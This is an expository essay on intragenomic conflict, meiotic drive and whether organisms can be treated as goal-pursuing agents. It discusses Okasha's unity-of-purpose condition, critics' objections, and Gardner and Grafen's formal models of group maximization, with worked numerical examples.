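# Intragenomic conflict and the unity of purpose needed to treat an organism as an agent

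## How genes in one body can have different interests

Intragenomic conflict occurs when natural selection favours genes in one body that push a trait in different directions. Most genes in an animal or plant reach the next generation by the same route, through the offspring of the body they share, so they tend to evolve effects that help that body reproduce. In certain flies, however, a chromosome destroys the sperm that lack it, and so ends up in nearly all of a male's offspring, although the male has fewer working sperm as a result. Biologists often explain an organism's traits as if the organism were an agent pursuing one goal, its own reproductive success. It is not obvious whether that explanation still works in cases like the flies', where part of the genome evolves in ways that harm the organism.

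A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission but either doesn't help the organism or harms it. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, trace the first reports to the 1920s, when the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson described a selfish chromosome in a fruit fly. Most biologists regarded these elements as curiosities for decades, but that view has changed. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe them as widespread across the tree of life.

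### Genes and how they reach the next generation

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects the body, usually by specifying a protein. Each gene has a particular place on a chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules in a cell's nucleus, and the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy that place are its alleles. Most animals have chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so an individual has two copies of nearly every gene, which may be the same allele or different ones. Meiosis is the cell division that produces gametes (sperm or eggs), which have only one chromosome from each pair.

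In ordinary meiosis, each of a gene's two copies has an even chance of entering any given gamete. This is Mendel's law of segregation, and geneticists call meiosis "fair" because of it. The law covers the ordinary chromosomes, or autosomes, which make up most of the genome. Sex chromosomes follow different rules. In mammals and many insects, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, and the sperm's sex chromosome determines the sex of the offspring. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, lie outside the nucleus and have their own small genome, usually inherited only from the mother.

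| Part of the genome | What a mother transmits | What a father transmits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosomes | One of each pair, to sons and daughters | One of each pair, to sons and daughters |
| X chromosome | One of her two, to sons and daughters | His only one, to daughters |
| Y chromosome | None | His only one, to sons |
| Mitochondria | Hers, to sons and daughters | Usually none |

These differences mean that the same event can multiply some of an individual's genes and not others. A daughter does not inherit her father's Y chromosome, and a son usually does not pass on the mitochondria he inherited from his mother. Biologists use a gene's "interests" to mean whatever would leave more copies of it in later generations, though genes don't literally want anything.

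An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood, but a gene can also multiply through its carrier's other relatives, since they may have inherited copies of it. Relatedness is the chance that a relative carries a copy by descent from a common ancestor. For an ordinary gene, it is one half between parent and child and between full siblings. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton used relatedness to define inclusive fitness, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness. If an animal gives up one offspring of its own to help a full sister raise three more, the gain is three times one half, or 1.5, and the loss is 1, so selection favours the help.

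Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, calculate inclusive fitness by starting from the offspring an individual would have had without any social interaction and adding only the effects which that individual causes. Help received from others is left out because otherwise the same offspring would count in two animals' totals. The measure also works cleanly only if the effects of different acts simply add together. Levin and Grafen concede this to the mathematical critics of inclusive fitness, but defend the measure as an approximation that lets field biologists make predictions without knowing the genetics of a trait.

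Relatedness is a property of genes, and genes in one body can differ in it. An ordinary gene in a father has a relatedness of one half to every child, whereas his Y chromosome has a relatedness of 1 to his sons and 0 to his daughters. Trivers argues in *Genetic conflict within the individual* that a gene on the Y that made fathers favour sons and neglect daughters should spread, and that the X and the ordinary chromosomes should then evolve resistance to it. Yet Trivers, who spent fifteen years surveying the literature with the biologist Austin Burt, knew of no good example of a male animal whose X or Y biases his behaviour towards his offspring in this way. He suggests that the ordinary genes may be too numerous for the sex chromosomes to prevail. A difference in inheritance therefore makes conflict possible, but showing that a trait reflects that conflict takes separate evidence.

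### Why fair transmission aligns genes

When an animal's meiosis is fair, an ordinary gene has a one-half chance of entering any particular sperm or egg, and nothing it does can improve those odds. It can affect how many offspring the animal has, and each additional offspring has an even chance of inheriting a copy. Help to relatives works the same way, discounted by relatedness. Every other ordinary gene in the animal is in the same position. If an allele for sharper eyes or one for thicker fur spreads, it does so because animals with that trait leave more offspring. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes the alleles as being in the same boat until meiosis separates them.

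In species that reproduce without sex, the alignment is simpler still, since offspring receive the whole genome and all the genes are passed on or lost together. Sex allows their interests to differ. Ågren and Clark explain that selfish genetic elements need sex because in an asexual lineage, or one that mostly fertilizes itself, a harmful element stays with the descendants it harms. Lineages without the element then out-reproduce them. Mating with unrelated individuals carries the element into new lineages, so it can keep multiplying while the damage spreads thinly over many families. Sex also puts two different alleles into one body, where one can gain at the other's expense.

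The ordinary picture of adaptation therefore depends largely on fairness. If every gene has the same even chance of being passed on, an allele can become common through selection only by benefiting its carriers or their kin. Trivers recalls that in the 1980s most biologists still relied on this assumption and sorted genes into good ones, which increase, bad ones, which decrease, and neutral ones, which drift at random. This scheme has no place for a gene that increases despite harming the organism.

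### How a harmful gene can spread

Such a gene needs a transmission advantage large enough to outweigh the harm. Drive is the transmission of a gene or chromosome to more than its fair half of the offspring. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, model a harmful driver simply enough that the logic can be followed by hand.

If a new driving allele appears in a few members of a large, randomly mating population, almost every carrier has one copy of the driver and one of the ordinary allele, because the driver is rare. The driver reduces a carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c, so carriers leave 1 − c offspring for every 1 that a non-carrier leaves. A share (1 + t)/2 of the carriers' offspring receives the driver, where t is the strength of the drive. This share ranges from one half when t is 0, which is fair meiosis, to all of the offspring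 when t is 1.

An ordinary allele in a non-carrier goes to half of the offspring, which gives it 1/2 copy per unit of reproduction. The driver gets (1 − c)(1 + t)/2. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the factor by which a rare driver multiplies in each generation, and the driver spreads when that factor is greater than 1:

(1 + t)(1 − c) > 1

The full equation in Scott and West's model leads to the same place. If p is the driver's frequency now, p′ its frequency in the next generation and w the average fitness of the population, then

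w p′ = (1 − c)[p² + p(1 − p)(1 + t)]

where p² stands for individuals with two copies of the driver and the other term for those with one. When p is very small, p² is negligible and w is close to 1, which leaves p′ ≈ (1 + t)(1 − c)p. Scott and West write the condition as c < t(1 − c), and that form has a direct reading: the offspring that carriers lose through harm must be fewer than the extra offspring that the driver enters through biased transmission.

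With 90 per cent transmission, t is 0.8, and the driver spreads if it reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by less than 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. In a stable population where a normal animal has two surviving offspring, 1,000 carriers would leave 2,000 young if the driver did no harm. If it reduces that number by 30 per cent, they leave 1,400, of which 90 per cent carry the driver, so the number of carriers rises to 1,260. With a 50 per cent reduction, they would leave 1,000 young, only 900 of them carriers, and the driver would die out. At 60 per cent transmission, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. Even a driver that reaches every offspring cannot spread if it reduces their number by more than half. When t is 0, the ordinary case, no harmful gene can spread.

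Trivers points out that a gene may help the organism and still be lost if fewer than half of its carriers' offspring inherit it, for instance because the rival allele at the same place on the chromosome drives. By the same arithmetic, an allele that gives its carriers 20 per cent more offspring but reaches only 35 per cent of them, rather than 50, has a factor of 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, and disappears.

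In this model, a driver that can spread when rare keeps spreading until every individual has two copies. Its transmission advantage then disappears because no rival allele remains, but it still harms every individual, so selection has left the whole population worse at reproducing. Real drivers often stop spreading before this point because some other disadvantage grows as they become common.

The model also assumes drive in both sexes, but many drivers show it in only one. The t-haplotype, a variant of a mouse chromosome, reaches about 90 per cent of a male carrier's offspring in single matings, according to Trivers, but females transmit it at the normal rate. Averaged over the two sexes, the factor is then 1.4(1 − c). If the driver reduces fitness equally in males and females, the largest reduction at which it can still spread drops from 44 per cent to about 29.

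A driver need not conflict with the rest of the genome over everything the body does. Scott and West separate genes that gain transmission by altering a trait of the organism from genes that gain it only by disabling rival sperm, such as Segregation Distorter in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. If Segregation Distorter also made the fly slower or weaker, the harm would reduce its own transmission along with that of every other gene, so selection on the driver and on the rest of the genome would favour removing the defect. By contrast, a driver that distorts a trait depends on the distortion for its extra copies. For example, a gene may shift the sex ratio of the offspring towards the sex that transmits it. The sex ratio that is best for the gene then differs from the one that is best for the organism, so selection on the gene and on the rest of the genome favours different ratios.

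### The organism as an agent

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction, usually start by asking what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, rather than with equations like these. They then observe what it actually does. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking, which means explaining an evolved entity's traits as if it were an agent with a goal and strategies for reaching it.

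Cracking a walnut takes a crow time and energy, so a crow feeding itself efficiently should choose nuts with more inside. In *Wild Carrion Crows Choose Walnuts Based on Visual and Weight Cues*, Hamano, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of nuts to wild crows in Japan. The birds took the larger nut in 80.9 per cent of 241 trials. For a second experiment, the researchers cracked pairs of similar-sized nuts, removed the kernel from one of each pair, and glued the shells shut again. They predicted that the crows would be equally likely to touch either nut first, since the two looked alike, but would take the full one after feeling the weight. First touches did not differ reliably from chance, and the crows took the full nut in 75 per cent of 80 trials. The study did not measure whether choosy crows raise more young, so the link from better nuts to higher fitness rests on theory.

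Agential thinking does not require an organism to literally want anything, though a crow may well literally want the heavier nut. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of that name, Wilson gives the example of a cactus, whose spines count as a strategy for surviving among animals that would eat it, although nobody supposes that the cactus has plans. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a "goal" in this usage means the evolutionary function of a behaviour, the reason it evolved. The term does not specify what happens in the animal's nervous system at the time.

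Some biologists would rather avoid such language. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, quote the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth, who objected that genes do not "want" anything and that evolution is a mechanical change in the frequencies of variants. That is true, and the spread condition above does not involve wants. Ågren and Patten respond that biologists can use agential thinking to find hypotheses and formal population genetics to check them. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues more strongly for agents. Biologists get testable predictions by working out the best value of a trait, and "best" has no meaning until they name an agent and its goal. They need not believe that any real trait has reached its best value, but a different choice of agent can yield a different prediction.

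The crow's feeding seems easy to explain as serving the crow's own goal, since a well-fed crow is good for practically every gene in it. Sperm-killing in a male fly is harder to explain this way, because he loses sperm and gains nothing. It is, however, what we would expect from the chromosome responsible, given the arithmetic of drive. Okasha holds that an organism counts as an agent only to the extent that its traits evolved to serve one overall goal. Other theorists place the agent elsewhere or draw the limits differently. They disagree about whether an organism's traits serve the goal of the organism or that of the particular genes that gain from each trait.

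## Okasha's condition that an organism's traits serve one goal

In his 2018 book, Okasha distinguishes two ways in which biologists speak of agents in evolution, which he calls type 1 and type 2 agential thinking. His condition applies only to type 1, which treats something that natural selection has produced, usually an organism, as an agent with a goal, as in the example of the cactus and its spines. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best variants and discards the rest.

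Okasha would drop type 2 thinking altogether because, as the philosopher Walter Veit explains in *Agential thinking* (2021), talk of Mother Nature makes selection look like a directed process leading to ever fitter organisms. This is misleading in cases of drive, where a harmful driver can spread until the whole population reproduces less well than before, an outcome that an agent trying to improve organisms would not have chosen. Type 2 thinking still has defenders, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett, who often uses it, and Hannah Rubin, who argued for it in a review of Okasha's book.

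According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. If selection doesn't reliably make organisms better at reproducing, the fact that a trait evolved by selection doesn't show that it serves its owner's reproduction. The case for type 1, which treats organisms as agents, therefore has to be empirical and depends on what the traits of actual organisms evolved to do.

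### From functions to goals

Biologists can usually explain a trait by its function, the effect for which selection favoured it, without mentioning goals. For example, when a female rat kills her malformed pups, the function is to save resources for young with better prospects. A biologist might also say that the rat knows the pups will not survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha asks what this description adds, since it rests on the same selective advantage.

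His answer is that functions and goals belong to different things. A function belongs to a trait, whereas a goal belongs to a whole organism. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal the antlers have. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but it is the meerkat that wants to warn its companions. Okasha compares this to a distinction that philosophers of psychology make between persons and parts of their brains: the cerebral cortex processes visual information, but the person sees the car coming and gets out of the way. A biologist who moves from functions to goals has therefore made a claim about how an organism's traits fit together. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

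1. Functions belong to traits, and goals belong to whole organisms.
2. To treat an organism as an agent is to treat the functions of its traits as means to one overall goal, the organism's fitness.
3. The functions can all be means to one goal only if they complement each other and do not work against each other.
4. Traits evolve complementary functions only if the genes behind them have the same evolutionary interests.
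5. So biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if conflict among its genes, and manipulation by parasites, are largely absent.

Okasha calls the condition in steps 2 and 3 "unity of purpose". Those steps are about what it means to attribute a goal to something, while step 4 is a claim about how evolution works.

Step 4 is stronger than it needs to be. Okasha writes that the genes must have "identical evolutionary interests", but the argument requires only that their interests coincide over the traits in question. Genes whose interests differ overall can still share an interest in most of the body's traits. A fly's X chromosome and its ordinary chromosomes are inherited differently, yet all of them do better if the fly sees well. If the interests had to be identical, every species with sex chromosomes, or with mitochondria inherited only from the mother, would fail the condition,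 whatever its traits. Okasha presumably means something weaker, since he concludes only that conflict must be "largely absent".

Okasha says the one goal is the organism's fitness, "or perhaps its inclusive fitness", and at least one of his examples seems to require inclusive fitness. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which leaves more room for the queen's offspring. This gives a worker no offspring of her own, so it serves her goal only if that goal includes the reproduction of relatives. If the goal were personal fitness alone, every sacrifice for kin would count as a failure of unity, and such failures would be common in a bee colony even if there were no conflict among the genes within each bee.

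### The comparison with persons

Okasha takes the idea of unity from philosophical work on human action. When we explain a person's actions by what she wants, we assume that her goals broadly fit together and that her actions tend to further them. A woman who is saving for a house and also wants to dine out every night has conflicting goals. If she wants to catch a train but walks away from the station, her action doesn't further her goal. Such lapses are common, and we still treat people as agents despite them. But Okasha argues that if someone's lapses were frequent and severe enough, we could no longer say what she believed or was trying to do. The philosophers Kennett and Matthews, in a passage that Veit quotes, add that agents also need unity over time, because many things people do make sense only as parts of longer projects.

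Okasha's biological example of conflicting goals is an ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its mandibles, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves its survival and reproduction, but the climbing works against both. Okasha writes that it is as if the ant had two incompatible goals, and he puts flies with sperm-killing X chromosomes in the same class.

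One could reply that the ant's own traits are fully unified, and that the climbing is a trait of the fluke, expressed in the ant's body. Presumably nothing in the ant's genome evolved to make it climb. This description seems fair, but it is much harder to give when the animal inherited the gene responsible from its own parents. So although the infected ant behaves in a way that doesn't serve it, it is a less convincing example of an animal divided against itself than an animal that inherited such a gene.

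As an example of an action that defeats the agent's own goal, Okasha imagines a mouse gene that causes a mother to kill any pup in her litter that lacks a copy of it. He remarks that such a gene could easily spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a mother with one copy of the gene has ten pups, that five inherit it, and that she has enough milk for six to survive. If she kills none, three of the survivors will carry the gene on average. If she kills the five pups without it, all five carriers survive, but she raises five young instead of six. A gene elsewhere in her genome, inherited independently of the killing gene, would then be in two and a half survivors on average instead of three. Selection would therefore favour any such gene that stopped the killing, as Okasha notes. The killing gene's advantage also depends on the shortage of milk. If there were enough for all ten pups, the gene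 would be in five survivors whether or not the mother killed the others.

The mother rat and the mother mouse both kill some of their young, and an observer might see no difference between them. But the rat's behaviour evolved because it helps her leave more surviving offspring, so a biologist can sensibly explain it by what she wants. The mouse's behaviour leaves her with fewer surviving offspring. Biologists could explain that it evolved because it multiplies the gene, but not by what the mouse is trying to achieve.

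Okasha presents the ant and the mouse as different kinds of failure, but the comparison with persons exaggerates the difference. Climbing the grass also defeats the ant's goal of surviving, and the mouse's killing also benefits something else, the gene. One could describe either case as a conflict of goals or as an action against a goal. Both behaviours are disqualified because they evolved by benefiting something other than the animal that performs them. The comparison with persons makes unity easier to understand, but its distinction between coherent goals and effective actions doesn't seem to add anything in biology.

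Okasha's claim is about when it makes sense to attribute goals to something, whether or not it has a mind. Trivers and the biologist David Haig have suggested that the genes a person inherits from their mother and father have conflicting effects on the person's psychology, but Okasha takes no position on this.

### Wilson's objections

In his 2018 book, Okasha defines unity of purpose as the condition that an organism's different traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Wilson points out that, read literally, the condition fails if even one trait evolved for any other reason. Because drive and similar conflicts are so common, he thinks it unlikely that any organism meets the condition.

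The book also states that treating an organism without this unity as an agent "will impede, not facilitate" our understanding of its adaptations. Wilson thinks this is false as a description and would make more sense as advice. The claim does seem too strong, since a biologist can learn a good deal about how an infected ant forages by asking what would serve the ant, even if its behavior in the evening does not serve it.

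Wilson accepts that Okasha allows for some disunity and never intended the strict reading. But the looser reading creates a different difficulty, because Okasha uses the condition to decide when biologists should stop treating the organism as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead. Okasha cites plants in which mitochondrial genes prevent the production of working pollen. He argues that this male sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why, if an agent can be somewhat disunited, we shouldn't keep treating the plant as the agent and say that it tolerates what its mitochondria do, or that it has decided on the whole to put up with being sterile.

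I̶t is easy enough to say this about the plant, but it explains very little.

The supposed tolerance gives no reason for the sterility to have evolved, or for the genes responsible to be in the mitochondria, which the plant passes on through its seeds and which therefore lose nothing when it makes no pollen. Interviewed about his book in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an episode of the Big Biology podcast, Okasha offers scientific usefulness as one test of whether to describe something in psychological terms. He doubts, for instance, that we gain anything by saying that a plant wants more sunlight when we have a good mechanical account of how it grows towards the light. By that test, the mitochondrial genes are the better explanation. Still, Wilson is right that the condition didn't settle the matter by itself, since we had to compare the two explanations.

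Okasha supports this point with the example of the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. Some workers have two different alleles of a gene called Gp-9, and they behead queens that have two copies of the same allele, probably recognising them by smell. The other allele causes the killing, and the beheaded queens lack it. Queens with two copies of it do not survive in any case. Biologists call this kind of allele a green beard, meaning that it gives its carriers a recognisable trait and makes them treat others according to whether they have that trait. A biologist who thinks of genes as agents would say that the allele's goal is to eliminate its competitor.

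Wilson doesn't see why we need to bring in the allele's goal. It is whole ants that detect a queen and attack her, so we could treat the ants as the agents. He notes that Okasha is wary of calling groups agents where an explanation in terms of individuals or genes is available. Wilson wants biologists to show similar restraint in the other direction and turn from organisms to genes only when they have to.

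But the mouse that kills her pups is a whole animal too, and Okasha's condition depends on whose reproduction a behaviour evolved to serve, not on who performs it. If beheading these queens lowers the workers' inclusive fitness, the workers are in the same position as the mouse, and an explanation that refers to their goals will be wrong. If it raises their inclusive fitness, Wilson can treat the ants as agents without appealing to the allele's goal. His description of the ants fits either case, so the example doesn't show that the condition fails, though it does show that a biologist needs to know a good deal about a behaviour's effects on fitness before applying the condition.

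Wilson also objects that genes meet Okasha's condition too easily. Groups often fail it because their members have selfish interests, but a gene seems to pass automatically, since the only goal anyone attributes to it is to outcompete the alternative alleles. Okasha himself grants that genes show neither goal-directed nor flexible behaviour, so they have very little in common with agents in the ordinary sense. The objection is fair, although Okasha treats unity of purpose as necessary for agency and does not suggest that it is sufficient.

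Wilson also questions the comparison with persons. People are often at odds with themselves, and our ordinary understanding of them fails only in extreme cases. We can easily explain why a smoker who wants to quit buys another packet by mentioning both desires. If this is the standard, an organism could contain much conflict and still count as an agent. I think Okasha's own account of the infected ant supports Wilson.

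 To say that the ant is pursuing two incompatible goals is already to treat it as an agent, though a divided one.

### Unity as a matter of degree

Okasha accepts that organisms only approximate unity of purpose, but argues that they usually come close because evolution has produced ways of limiting internal conflict, such as fair meiosis, the inheritance of mitochondria from one parent, and programmed cell death. Talk of organisms and their goals therefore reflects a "real pattern in nature" that functions alone don't capture. A list of the functions of a crow's traits would cover its eyesight, its beak and its caution separately. Treating the crow as an agent adds that these traits all tend towards the same result, which gives biologists a reason to expect the same of a trait that nobody has studied yet. That reason weakens as conflict within the crow increases.

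In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Veit reads Okasha as holding that agency comes in degrees. Economists similarly treat a firm or a household as a single agent. They need the conflict among its members to be small, though they don't suppose that the firm has a mind. In *Agential thinking*, Veit calls Okasha's definition vague but good enough for a rough distinction between justified and unjustified talk of agents.

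Gardner objects to Okasha's whole approach, which asks how well the concept of an agent describes organisms. He argues that biologists care about what the concept helps them predict, and that a scientific concept should be judged by its usefulness, not its philosophical tidiness. Veit replies that the popularity of agential thinking among biologists is poor evidence of its usefulness, because people find it so hard to resist. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, adults who watched a film of a circle and two triangles moving in and out of a larger shape attributed intentions to the shapes. If people see goals in triangles, the ease with which a goal-based explanation comes to mind is little evidence that it is right, and some independent check seems necessary.

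It is less obvious when biologists should check for unity. Veit would have them do the empirical work first and talk of agents only once they understand how selection has acted. That would be safe, but it would largely give up the benefit Gardner values most, help in finding hypotheses. Biologists could instead begin by assuming unity and treat a failed prediction as a possible sign of conflict. The assumption would do harm only if they refused to give it up. Okasha warns that someone who treats a fly with a sperm-killing chromosome as a fully unified agent will not understand what they see. But a biologist who expects the male to make plenty of working sperm, and finds that all the sperm carrying a Y chromosome are missing, has learned where to look for conflict.

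Even with good data, it can be hard to tell whether two functions oppose each other. Veit describes experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which mutant cells produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of the liquid, where they can get oxygen. Some of their descendants stop making the glue but still share in the oxygen. These cells, which biologists call cheats, multiply until the mat collapses, but they can also leave a doomed mat and start a new one. In 2014 Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported that groups of bacteria whose life cycle used the cheats achieved higher fitness than groups in a regime that purged them. The cheats seem to work against the group over the life of one mat, but over several generations of mats they look more like its means of reproduction.

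Okasha does not specify how much conflict is too much, or how to add it up. A male fly may lose half his sperm because of one chromosome while nearly all his other traits serve his reproduction. He is almost perfectly unified if we count traits, but may not be if we weigh them by their effect on his fitness.

Okasha also leaves it unclear whether a conflict over one trait counts against treating the whole organism as an agent or only against explaining that trait by the organism's goal. He describes the fly and the ant as partly disunited, which suggests that a biologist may treat the fly as an agent when studying its courtship but not when studying its sperm. That seems sensible, but it weakens his opening argument, which distinguished goals from functions on the ground that functions apply to one trait at a time and goals to the whole organism. If biologists have to decide trait by trait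 whether the organism counts as an agent, attributing a goal to it is much closer to attributing a function to a trait than he allows.

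## The view that suppressed conflict makes a group a single maximizer

Okasha is vague about how much conflict is permissible. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to work out mathematically when natural selection makes an entity act as if it were maximizing something. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) extended his method from organisms to groups. Gardner and Grafen could fully justify treating a group as a single maximizer only where no selection takes place within it. This result does not automatically apply to genomes, although it looks like an exact version of Okasha's unity of purpose, since an organism is in some respects a group of genes.

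### What it means to act as if maximizing

Grafen's project, which he calls formal Darwinism, responds to a disagreement among biologists. Those who study animals in the field routinely assume that selection leads organisms to act as if maximizing their fitness. According to Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, most mathematical population geneticists have held that selection does not maximize fitness in any useful sense. One reason was that a population's average fitness can fall. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish animals have more offspring than generous ones. As selfishness spreads, every animal has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness drops.

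Grafen answers that average fitness is the wrong quantity, because it belongs to a population. Biologists who call an animal's eye well designed are comparing it with other eyes the same animal could have had. Grafen represents this comparison with an optimization programme, a device from economics. The programme has an instrument (whatever the agent can vary), a set of available options, and a function that scores each option. The score is the maximand, the quantity the agent behaves as if it were trying to maximize. For an animal, the instrument is its phenotype (its body and behaviour). In the simplest model, the maximand is the number of its sperm or eggs that contribute to offspring. The programme does not imply that any animal has reached the maximum.

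To justify the programme, Grafen proves a set of links between how well the agents are doing and how gene frequencies change. One link is that if every animal has the best available phenotype, no new genetic variant can spread. If all the links hold, a biologist who knows how each phenotype scores can tell in which direction selection will change gene frequencies, and it makes sense to say that the animals act as if maximizing that score.

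*A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen, 2002) gave the first proofs, which covered organisms that do not interact socially. Grafen later added interactions between relatives, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximized. The 2002 proofs assume no mutation, fair meiosis, and the same pattern of inheritance for all the genes contributing to a trait. These assumptions exclude drive, as well as conflict between, for example, mitochondrial and nuclear genes. The proofs therefore show what follows if an organism is free of internal conflict, but they cannot establish that it is.

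### Selection between groups and within them

For the genetic side of the links, Grafen uses an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let pᵢ be the frequency of a gene within animal i, which is 0, one half or 1 in an animal with paired chromosomes, and let wᵢ be the animal's fitness. If parents transmit their genes fairly, the gene's frequency among the offspring is the average of wᵢpᵢ divided by the average fitness w. Subtracting the old frequency gives the change, Δp:

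w Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ)

Cov stands for covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Here it is positive when animals with more of the gene tend to have higher fitness. The full equation has a second term for any difference between the gene's frequency in a parent and its frequency in that parent's successful sperm or eggs. Drive makes this term positive for the driver, and Grafen's assumption of fair meiosis removes it.

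In 1972 Price split the covariance in two for populations that live in groups. If W is a group's average fitness and P the gene's frequency in that group, then

w Δp = Cov(W, P) + the average, over all groups, of Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) inside the group

The first part measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 asexual animals, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each animal's fitness is 1 plus 0.5 times the share of altruists in its group, minus 0.1 if the animal is an altruist.

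| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of an altruist | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Fitness of a selfish member | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average fitness of the group | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 78.8 per cent | 18.5 per cent |

The proportion of altruists falls within each group, but rises from 50 to 51.7 per cent in the whole population because the group with more altruists produces 132 offspring and the other produces 108.

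The groups' average fitnesses are 0.12 above and below the overall average of 1.2, and their shares of altruists are 0.3 above and below one half. The covariance between groups is therefore 0.12 × 0.3, or 0.036, and dividing by 1.2 gives a between-group part of +0.030. The covariance inside each group is −0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −0.016. Dividing by 1.2 again gives a within-group part of −0.013, so the net change is +0.017.

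### When a group counts as a maximizer

Gardner and Grafen treat the group as the agent and its phenotype as the instrument. The options are all the phenotypes the group could have, and the maximand is the group's expected reproductive success, averaged over its members. They took this maximand from earlier writers on superorganisms, which are groups integrated enough to resemble organisms, and they note that the method would allow a different one.

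They then ask whether six links hold. Two kinds of group do well. In a clonal group the members are genetically identical, so selection has no genetic variation to act on within the group. Gardner's example is the Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of clonally related animals. In a group with repressed competition the members may differ genetically, but they all have the same expected fitness. Some can still end up sterile, provided that their prospects were equal beforehand. Either condition reduces the within-group part of Price's equation to zero.

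| Link | Clonal groups | Repressed competition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, no gene changes in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant would spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
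| If groups differ, each gene's change equals its covariance with relative group fitness | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The two failures under repressed competition have the same cause. A better group phenotype may require several members to carry particular new variants, and those variants might not come together in one group. In a clonal group, a single new variant is enough because every member has it. Gardner and Grafen therefore consider the case for treating a group as an agent complete for clonal groups and partial for groups with repressed competition.

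In the last column, "fails" means that the link is unreliable, as the altruist example shows. Group fitness alone predicts that altruism will rise by 0.030, almost twice the true figure. If the cost of altruism doubles to 0.2, group fitness still predicts a rise of about 0.023, but altruism declines by about 0.004. If half of each group are altruists and the cost is the original 0.1, the groups are equally fit, so group fitness predicts no change, but altruism falls from 50 to about 48 per cent.

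The state in which groups do best is also not stable under selection in this example. A group's average fitness is highest, at 1.4, when all its members are altruists. A single selfish mutant in such a group of 100 would have a fitness of 1.495 and would spread, although the group's average would fall slightly. In a population with no altruists, where every group has an average fitness of 1, a single altruist would have a fitness of only 0.905 and would disappear, so that population is stable even though all its groups are far below the maximum of 1.4.

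If the members of each group shared its reproduction equally, everyone in the first group would have a fitness of 1.32 and everyone in the second 1.08. The within-group part would then be zero, and the change would be exactly the +0.030 that group fitness predicts. Without such sharing, a gene's success also depends on who inside the group reproduces, which group fitness does not measure, so group fitness cannot be the maximand. Gardner and Grafen leave open whether someone will find another quantity that works despite competition within groups, as Hamilton's inclusive fitness did for individuals that help their relatives.

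### Is a complete absence of conflict necessary?

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson (not the Wilson who reviewed Okasha's book) think the standard is too strict. Their 2011 paper *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* argues that a trait is a group adaptation if it evolved because selection between groups dominated. Altruism can become nearly universal while some selection within groups still opposes it, and they see no reason to deny that it then evolved for the group's benefit. In the worked case, the between-group part is more than twice as large as the within-group part, so continued selection of that kind would meet their standard.

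The philosopher Ellen Clarke concludes in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that Sober and Wilson's position and Gardner and Grafen's are each consistent, and that no fact can settle which definition of adaptation to use. Sober and Wilson want a definition that allows adaptations at different levels to oppose each other, whereas Gardner and Grafen want all of an entity's adaptations to serve the same purpose. Gardner and Grafen's stricter standard therefore seems to be the relevant one for unity of purpose. A group could meet Sober and Wilson's standard by having many traits that evolved for its benefit, even while selection among its members kept undermining other traits.

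Gardner and Grafen do not expect any real species to be completely free of selection within groups. They would apply their result wherever such selection has a negligible effect on the traits in question, as in honeybee colonies, where workers eat one another's eggs. That is sensible, but their proof covers only groups with no internal selection and does not show how quickly predictions get worse as conflict increases.

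### Okasha and Paternotte's re-examination

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the method but find that the results depend on how "no scope for selection" is defined. One possible definition requires that no gene actually present is changing in frequency. Grafen's original definition is more demanding because it covers every way genes could be distributed among the individuals, including genes that nobody has.

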